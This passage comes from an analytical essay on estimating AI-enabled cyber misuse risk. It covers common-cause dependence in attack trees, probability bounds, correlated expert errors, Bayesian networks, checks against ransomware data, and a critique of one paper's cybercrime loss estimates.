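*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta-factor model as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Suppose two pumps each fail 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. If instead 10% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause (β = 10%), that cause disables both pumps 0.1% of the time, and coinciding separate failures bring the total to about 0.108%. Losing both pumps is then about 11 times as likely as it would be if their failures were independent.

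In an attack tree, a step's success takes the place of a component's failure. Suppose each of five steps succeeds half the time and β is 20%. A shared AI capability then carries the attacker through all five steps in 0.2 × 50% = 10% of attempts. In the other 90%, each step must succeed independently 44.4% of the time to keep its overall rate at 50%:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.5

The whole attack therefore succeeds with a probability of

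0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444⁵ = 11.6%

This is almost four times the 3.1% for independent steps. Engineers would normally subtract the common part from the total, which gives 40% instead of 44.4%. The simpler method changes little when failures are rare, but here it would lower each step's overall success rate from 50% to 46%.

β largely determines the result. A β of 10% gives 7.3%, and a β of 50% gives 25.3%. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that even for machinery, engineers usually know a lot about total failure rates and very little about the common-cause share. Without that data, analysts can derive β from qualitative features of the system. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) discusses such methods for digital control systems in nuclear plants, and gives each group of components with a shared cause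 its own β. An analyst of AI misuse could similarly use one β for steps that rely on the same AI model and another for steps that the same security tool monitors, though both values would be guesses at present.

Data on pairs of steps would help, but they would not determine how often all the steps succeed together. In the two-attacker example, any two steps both succeed in 41% of attempts. A beta-factor model that matches this figure gives 39% for all five steps, whereas the true rate is 29.5%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models that agree on every pair of components and differ only in how often larger groups fail together. The beta-factor model is the all-or-nothing case, so it would suit an AI agent that completes either every step or none, but not one that is good at three steps and can't do the other two.

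### Limits that hold under any dependence

An analyst who knows each step's average success rate but nothing about how the steps are related can still limit the answer. For an AND gate with n children, the lower limit is

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ – (n – 1), or zero if this is negative

and the upper limit is the smallest of the probabilities. For an OR gate, the lower limit is the largest probability, and the upper limit is the sum of all of them or 100%, whichever is less. These are known as the Fréchet bounds.

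Suppose four steps succeed in 85%, 90%, 90% and 85% of attempts, so their failure rates add up to 50%. In the worst case for the attacker, every failure ruins a different attempt, and half of the attempts still succeed. In the best case, the failures overlap as much as possible, and 85% succeed. Multiplying the success rates gives 59%, near the lower end of this range. For five steps at 50% each, the limits are zero and 50%, a range too wide to be much use.

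The data theft example gives a narrower range. Route A works 30% of the time and route B 20%, so attackers who try both get in between 30% and 50% of the time. Half of those who get in manage to remove the data, so the theft succeeds in 15% to 25% of attempts.

Analysts can often reasonably assume that success at some steps never makes success at others less likely. For an AND gate, the lower limit then rises to the product of the step probabilities. For an OR gate, the upper limit falls to the value for independent routes, so the data theft succeeds in 15% to 22% of attempts. The assumption can fail if, for example, working quickly gets an AI agent into a network more often but also alerts the security team, which makes the later steps harder.

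These limits apply when each step value describes all attackers. If each value describes only the attackers who completed the earlier steps, the product accounts for dependence exactly and needs no such limits, though the values may still be wrong.

### Errors that move together

Events in an attack can depend on each other, and so can errors in the analyst's estimates. The two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse because the arithmetic can be identical. Suppose the attackers in the first example are all alike, but the analyst doesn't know whether they succeed at each step 90% or 10% of the time and considers both equally likely. The expected success rate is again 29.5%. In 1,000 attempts, however, a mixture of skilled and unskilled attackers would succeed about 295 times, whereas attackers who are all alike would succeed either about 590 times or not at all. A government preparing for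 a bad year would need to know which of these situations it faces.

The simulation by Murray and colleagues allows for some shared error by taking all the values in a run from one expert. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps an 80% chance and another gives each 50%. Ignoring the experts' own ranges, the two ways of drawing values compare as follows:

| Method | Average result | 5th to 95th percentile |
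|---|---|---|
| One expert for the whole run | 17.9% | 3.1–32.8% |
| A randomly chosen expert for each step | 11.6% | 5.0–20.5% |

Choosing between the two experts separately at each step halves the width of the range and lowers the average by about a third. Most runs then combine high values from one expert with low values from the other, so they represent a view that neither expert holds.

This method keeps the disagreement between experts but not the errors shared across one expert's estimates. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues draw a separate value for every factor in each run. They considered copulas, which make values vary together without changing the distribution of each one, but left them out for simplicity. If an expert misjudges how well small firms defend themselves, the resulting errors can therefore cancel across steps. For the baseline, the team published only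 one range per step, so there are no separate expert estimates to choose between.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example of four quantities with an error factor of 3, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, measured on a logarithmic scale, raises the combined factor from 9 to about 32:

ln F = √(4 + 12 × 0.5) × ln 3, so F ≈ 32

Correlation can also raise the expected risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of actors varies with the chance of success, although a better chance should attract more of them. For example, AI might be equally likely to prove weak, with 10 actors succeeding in 6% of attempts, or strong, with 20 actors succeeding in 12%. If each actor makes 200 attempts a year, the two cases give 120 and 480 successes a year, or 300 on average. Multiplying the average number of actors (15) by 200 attempts and the average success rate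 (9%) gives only 270.

Shared errors can be an advantage when estimating uplift. If the harm per successful attack has an error factor of 3 and AI doesn't change it, the error cancels when the analyst divides the AI-assisted risk by the baseline. Drawing the harm separately for the two cases would prevent the cancellation and add an error factor of 4.7 to the uplift. Each run should therefore use the same value in both trees for anything AI doesn't change.

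### What a Bayesian network costs

A Bayesian network can represent most of these dependencies directly. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes attack trees and fault trees as special cases of such networks. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its inputs' states. For an AND gate, the table has 100% where all the inputs succeed and zero everywhere else. The converted tree gives the same results as the original, but the analyst can replace the zeros and add arrows between steps.

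*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) summarises a simple procedure by Qin and Lee for converting an attack tree into a Bayesian network, in which every node of the tree becomes a node of the network. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer instead use a tree for the attacks and defences and a Bayesian network for the actions that depend on each other. This keeps the diagram readable and limits the extra work to those actions.

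Extra arrows require extra numbers. These are the counts for nine steps that can each succeed or fail:

| Model | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Chain, each value for attackers who completed the earlier steps | 9 |
| One shared cause with two states, such as high or low skill | 19 |
| One shared cause with three states | 29 |
| Two independent shared causes, with three and two states | 57 |
| Every step depends on every earlier step | 511 |

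Of the 511 numbers in the last row, only nine affect the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The rest apply only to attackers who have already failed at a step. Murray and colleagues use this to keep their network small, and accept that they can't use it to calculate some other probabilities, such as the chance that one tactic succeeds given success at another.

Even one shared cause would have added a lot of work to their study. Each expert gave 50 estimates, 30 of them probabilities. Estimating those probabilities separately for three levels of attacker skill would have raised the 30 to 90 and the total to 110, not counting estimates of how common each level is. For some nodes, a "noisy OR" reduces the work. If five causes can each produce the same effect, a full table has 32 rows, but a noisy OR needs only five numbers, one for each cause's chance of producing the effect alone. It assumes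 that the causes work independently, which brings back some of the independence that the network was meant to remove.

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks partly because they can produce meaningful results from scarce data. They also warn that a complex network may not have enough data, that collecting more is slow and expensive, and that someone has to keep reviewing both the structure and the numbers. For a large network of AI misuse, these warnings seem more important than the recommendation. A network can combine expert judgement with data consistently, but if experts have to guess most of its table entries, the detail adds little evidence.

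A small network is worth the effort when AI changes who attacks. If AI attracts so many amateurs that the skilled share in the two-attacker example falls from 50% to 20%, the success rate per attempt drops from 29.5% to 11.8%, even though no attacker has become worse. An analyst using a chain would have to revise all five step values, with step 2 falling from 82% to 65%, while an analyst using a network with skill as a shared cause would change only the skilled share. If the skilled attackers make as many attempts as before, the number of successful attacks stays almost the same, so the lower success rate doesn't mean lower risk.

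## Checking the estimate and reporting it

Experts have to spend time on every step or shared cause added to the tree, and that time is wasted if they could estimate the risk just as well by judging the attack as a whole. Researchers have compared the two approaches on problems other than cyberattacks and found that breaking a problem down helps only sometimes.

### Does breaking an attack into steps help?

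Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw a tree with six named causes and a branch for "all other problems", and attributed 7.8% of failures to that branch. Another group saw the same tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, attributing 22% to that branch instead of 44%.

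An expert looking at an attack tree will probably underestimate the ways into a network that it leaves out, so a leak term based on that expert's judgement is likely to be too small. The study also found that people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one. If an analyst splits "deceive an employee" into emails and phone calls, the estimate for deception may rise even without new evidence.

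MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied when decomposition, or multiplying estimates of the parts, is more accurate than a direct guess. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not for six other problems. Their own experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, showed the same pattern, and decomposition often made estimates of ordinary quantities worse. Decomposition should therefore help with estimating the worldwide number of ransomware attempts. It is less clear that it would help with a success rate of around 50%, and the problems studied involved quantities rather than probabilities.

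A recent test with AI forecasters gives some support to breaking questions down. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a language model forecast 500 events, with and without answers to three to five subquestions about each. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and the subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. Forecasts made with subquestions also scored better in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions.

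However, the subquestions also came with extra research done two days later, and the model used the answers as background instead of multiplying them. The whole gain came from better calibration, meaning that, for example, events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

A critic of the SaferAI models has argued that experts would give better estimates if the team described an AI system to them in full and asked directly about the yearly damage. An expert estimating the total can allow for effects that the models leave out. For example, profitable attacks attract more criminals, companies that lose money improve their defences, and criminals may already have hit the easiest targets. Any of these could change the result more than a better estimate for lateral movement would.

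The modelers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer and agreed more readily on the answers. They cited a textbook that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 supporting detailed questions, but conceded that combining the answers might cancel the benefit. The critic considered easy agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. Experts who agree about every step but not about the total must disagree with the model that connects the two, and the method hides that disagreement.

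The modelers answered that experts who estimate the total may be picturing different attacks. But experts can also misread narrow questions, as two did in the pilot study by Murray and colleagues.

The critic has the stronger case about the size of the total, because the missing effects could be large and nobody has shown that the detailed method is more accurate for cyber risk. But a single figure for yearly damage doesn't show which part of an attack AI makes easier, which is one of the modelers' main reasons for modeling an attack in steps. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct estimate to calibrate the model, but they have lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

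### A separate estimate for the whole attack

Asking each expert how many of 100 attempts at the whole attack would succeed is a useful check that takes a few minutes, provided they answer before they see the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who receive a finished baseline may stay too close to its values. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then agree on one, but that takes much more work.

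Suppose an expert estimates the overall chance of success in the small-business ransomware scenario at 10%, while the step probabilities multiply to 6.4%. Multiplying each of the nine uncertain step probabilities by about 1.05 would close the gap (raising exfiltration from 85% to 89%, for example), so the two estimates agree well enough.

If the expert says 40, each step would have to be 23% more likely to succeed, which would put four of them above 100%. Small errors spread evenly over the steps can't explain the gap. The expert may be counting only serious attempts, or including attack routes that the model omits. If the expert's figure is outside the feasible range for the root, at least one input must be wrong or describe something else.

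A published success rate may be unusable as a whole-attack estimate because its source defines an attack too broadly. The data that Murray and colleagues collected include a claim that 90% of attacks fail or cause no financial loss, which implies a success rate of about 10%, the same as the expert's estimate. But the same source counts 4,000 attacks a day. Even if this is a worldwide figure, 10% of it would be about 12,000 costly attacks a month, whereas ransomware gangs claim 600 to 800. The source must be using a much broader definition of an attack, so its match with the expert's estimate is a coincidence.

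### Totals that the model hasn't used

An incident total can test a model only if the analyst didn't use it to choose the inputs. For ransomware, one candidate is the estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that victims worldwide paid about $813 million in a year, which Murray and colleagues used as a sanity check. Their ten groups would collect

10 × 200 × 6.4% × 30% × $550,000 = $21 million

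a year. The groups have about 100 members, or 3.3% of the roughly 3,000 people whom the team assumes to be in the business. The same share of $813 million is $27 million, so the model passes. It would also pass with twice as many attempts and half the success rate, because the total depends only on their product.

Another record matches the model less closely. According to figures in the cyber report, US victims paid $91 million in ransoms in about 1,700 LockBit attacks between 2020 and 2023, or roughly $53,500 per attack. The model's estimate is three times as high, at $165,000 per successful attack. Using the lower figure would reduce the harm per success by only 14%, from $815,000 to about $704,000, because the other $650,000 is the cost of recovery. Ransom totals can't be used to check that cost, so the analyst needs a separate source, such as insurance claims.

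A third check is whether a group's income would cover its costs. In the model, each group receives about $2.1 million a year in ransoms and keeps $1.7 million after paying the ransomware operator's 20% share. The report includes an estimate that a group's running costs are $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, so it could make a profit. The LockBit records suggest only 3.3 successes a year if an affiliate is a whole group. At that rate, a group would keep about $440,000 a year and soon go out of business.

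This seems to favour the higher success rate, but the team wasn't sure how large a group the cost estimate covered. Ten people earning $30,000 each, the report's figure for a Russian cyber expert, would cost $300,000 plus some software, so a group that size could survive on $440,000. The analyst would need better cost data for the check to settle the question.

### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity check shows how much the result depends on each input. The simplest version changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their most likely values. Starting from yearly harm of $102 million, the ranges in the ransomware baseline give:

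| Input | Range | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1–40 | $10–408 million |
| Attempts per group | 75–500 | $38–255 million |
| Execution | 20–90% | $41–184 million |
| Initial access | 25–90% | $43–153 million |
| Privilege escalation | 25–90% | $36–131 million |
| Lateral movement | 50–80% | $78–126 million |

Further research on the number of groups would therefore narrow the estimate more than research on any single step. But the steps together matter about as much as the number of groups. In the simulation with the AI of October 2025, the 95th percentile for the chance of a successful attack was almost 40 times the 5th, and the number of groups had a similar spread.

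This helps explain a result in the cyber report that seems to contradict the table. Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total risk changes once the value of one factor is known. They found that the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm contribute similarly to the uncertainty. They treated the chance of success as one factor, while the table splits it into steps.

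The source of the uplift is a separate question, for which the team used Shapley values, a method of dividing a total among the factors that produced it. In a model that only multiplies, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its own increase. With the AI of October 2025, execution rises from 50% to 61%, a factor of 1.22, and the five technical steps that the simulated experts estimated rise by a combined factor of 1.61. Execution's share is therefore

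ln 1.22 / ln 1.61 = 42%

Initial access accounts for 20% and impact for 5%. The team scales the shares in each scenario to total 100%, ignoring minus signs, so a factor can have a large share in a scenario where the risk hardly changes. A defender choosing what to protect should look at the size of the uplift as well as the shares.

These methods don't test the model's structure, so the analyst also has to recalculate the result with an OR gate in place of a CHOICE gate, with a leak term, or with skilled and unskilled attackers kept separate. Each of these changes can affect the result more than varying a step's probability across its whole range.

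### Tests with a known answer

An analyst can test the method on a case where the answer is known. The easiest test uses invented attackers, such as the skilled and unskilled ones whose true success rate over five steps was 29.5%. One person sets up the example and gives a second person only the kind of data a real analyst would have. If the second person multiplies the average step rates and reports 3.1%, the method has failed.

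Cyber ranges allow a more realistic test. Before testers run a new model, experts estimate its chance of completing each stage. The analyst multiplies these estimates and compares the product with the share of runs that complete every stage. A dozen runs can expose only large errors, such as a predicted success rate of 20% when all 12 runs succeed. Bosse and colleagues point out that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many outcomes. On a cyber range, it would take about 180 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

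A cyber range also has no criminals who choose targets or victims who decide whether to pay. To test those parts of a model, an analyst could build it using only data available at the end of one year and then predict the next year's ransom payments. But AI, law enforcement and defences all change during that year, so a wrong prediction doesn't show which input was wrong.

A panel of US experts writes in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that no widely accepted frameworks exist for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking how these abilities change. The panel thinks AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, which makes it hard for policymakers to judge how strongly to respond.

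The problem is older than AI, since the panel's instructions mention a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity". The National Academies text contains no formal findings or recommendations, but despite the lack of good measurements it confidently predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. It also says that organisations everywhere will need better security.

### A total of $500 billion

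The thresholds paper by Anterola and colleagues shows why a report should state where its total comes from. It divides the world's cybercrime into ten types of attack and gives each a number of attempts, a success rate and a loss per success. The resulting losses add up to exactly $500 billion a year, the outside estimate that the paper starts from. This match doesn't confirm the values, because the researchers chose them to reach that total. They could have doubled the losses from phishing for login details from $80 billion to $160 billion, cut all other losses by 19%, and still reached $500 billion.

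The outside estimate has a wide 90% interval, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and includes what organisations spend on defence. The FBI separately counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, but this is only a lower limit because many victims never report a crime.

To estimate what AI adds, Anterola and colleagues assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview leads to extra attempts. For phishing, they assume 20% more attempts, with a success rate of 12%:

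80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

All ten types add up to $67.9 billion a year if any customer can use the model online. The paper compares this with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from a California law on AI safety. The law's figure applies to a single incident, so a yearly total above $1 billion doesn't mean any one attack would meet the legal definition of a catastrophe.

Since every loss in the model is proportional to the starting total, the added harm is too:

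| Who can use the model | Total of $100 billion | Total of $500 billion | Total of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Any online customer | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Any online customer, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

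The conclusion about unrestricted online access holds across the whole range, because even the lowest figure is more than 13 times the benchmark. That figure would fall below $1 billion only if AI increased the number of attempts by no more than about 1%, instead of the 10–20% that the paper assumes for the most important types.

The conclusion about vetted customers is much weaker. The added harm stays below $1 billion in every column, but at the highest total it exceeds the paper's alternative benchmark of $500 million. The estimate also depends on guesses about how well vetting works, such as the guess that it removes 99.9% of the risk from the least skilled criminals. If vetting let through 1.6 times as much risk as assumed, the added harm at the highest total would exceed $1 billion.

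The safeguards a developer would need also depend on the total. To stay below $1 billion, they would have to cut exposure to 7.4% of its level under unrestricted access if the total is $100 billion, or to 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

Even the conclusion that survives is of limited use, because the $1 billion benchmark can't separate Mythos Preview from much weaker models. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completes the cyber range would still add $49.9 billion, almost all of it through phishing, invoice fraud and other common crimes. Anterola and colleagues instead base their lowest capability limit on whether a model can complete the range at all.

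### What the headline figure leaves out

The $67.9 billion doesn't include any benefit to defenders. Anterola and colleagues set defensive AI to zero and then test what happens if it prevents part of the added harm from common crimes, where they expect it to work best:

| Share of added common crime that defensive AI prevents | Added harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
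| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | about $18 billion |

Even in the last row, the added harm is far above $1 billion, and with a starting total of $100 billion it would still be about $3.7 billion. But this test assumes that defensive AI prevents only the crime that AI adds, when better spam filters and faster repairs would also stop attacks by criminals who don't use AI. If defensive AI reduced existing cybercrime by 14%, it would cancel the whole $67.9 billion. The paper therefore supports a conclusion only about the harm that AI adds through attackers, and can't show whether AI increases cybercrime overall.

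Murray and colleagues also leave out defenders' use of AI, because they expect attackers to adopt it faster. According to the National Academies panel, AI can easily speed up finding a weakness and writing an attack, while repairing systems and coordinating a response involve many people and can't be rushed without breaking something. This supports the view that attackers gain more at first, but it doesn't support any particular offset.

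Another omission, which may be just as important, lowers the estimate. The paper applies the higher AI-assisted success rates only to extra attempts, as if AI didn't help anyone who was already attacking. If existing attackers reached the same rates for the six most common types of attack, the added harm would rise from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion. The paper's figure is therefore not an upper bound, although Anterola and colleagues call it one because it ignores defensive AI. With vetted customers only and a starting total of $1 trillion, the added harm would be about $1.6 billion, which is above the benchmark.

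### What to put in the report

A reader should be able to see all this without reconstructing the calculation. A short report needs five entries, filled in here for the thresholds paper:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Extra losses from cybercrime worldwide in one year if any customer can use a model like Claude Mythos Preview online, compared with no AI |
| Source of each value | Total losses: outside estimate. Attempts, success rates and losses by type: fitted to that total. AI-assisted success against large companies: ten cyber-range runs. Extra attempts and other AI-assisted success rates: the researchers' assumptions |
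| Ranges | $13.6–135.8 billion from the uncertainty in total losses alone. No ranges for the other inputs |
| Unresolved conflicts | Success against large companies is 60% on the range but 8.4% from the steps, which would lower the headline to about $52 billion. Existing attackers may also benefit from AI. The effect of defensive AI is unknown |
| Conclusion that holds | Attackers' use of AI adds more than $1 billion a year, before subtracting AI's benefits to defenders, unless it adds only about 1% to the number of attempts |

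The second entry should name a source for every value, including those for the steps, and mark the values that are guesses. If the analyst has run a simulation, the third entry should give its percentiles. The range above comes from a single input, so the true uncertainty is wider. Murray and colleagues recommend simulation for this purpose, and Anterola and colleagues leave it for future work.

For some decisions, the expected harm isn't enough. Suppose an attack method has a 90% chance of causing $20 million in damage next year and a 10% chance of causing $500 million. The expected harm is $68 million, which is below a limit of $100 million, but the worse outcome is five times the limit. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. They also warn that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate, so the analyst should model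 them separately instead of taking them from the top of an ordinary range.

The nine scenarios in the cyber report are narrowly defined, so the sum of their risks leaves out every attack that nobody modelled. A government that treated that sum as the world's cyber risk would underestimate the risk.
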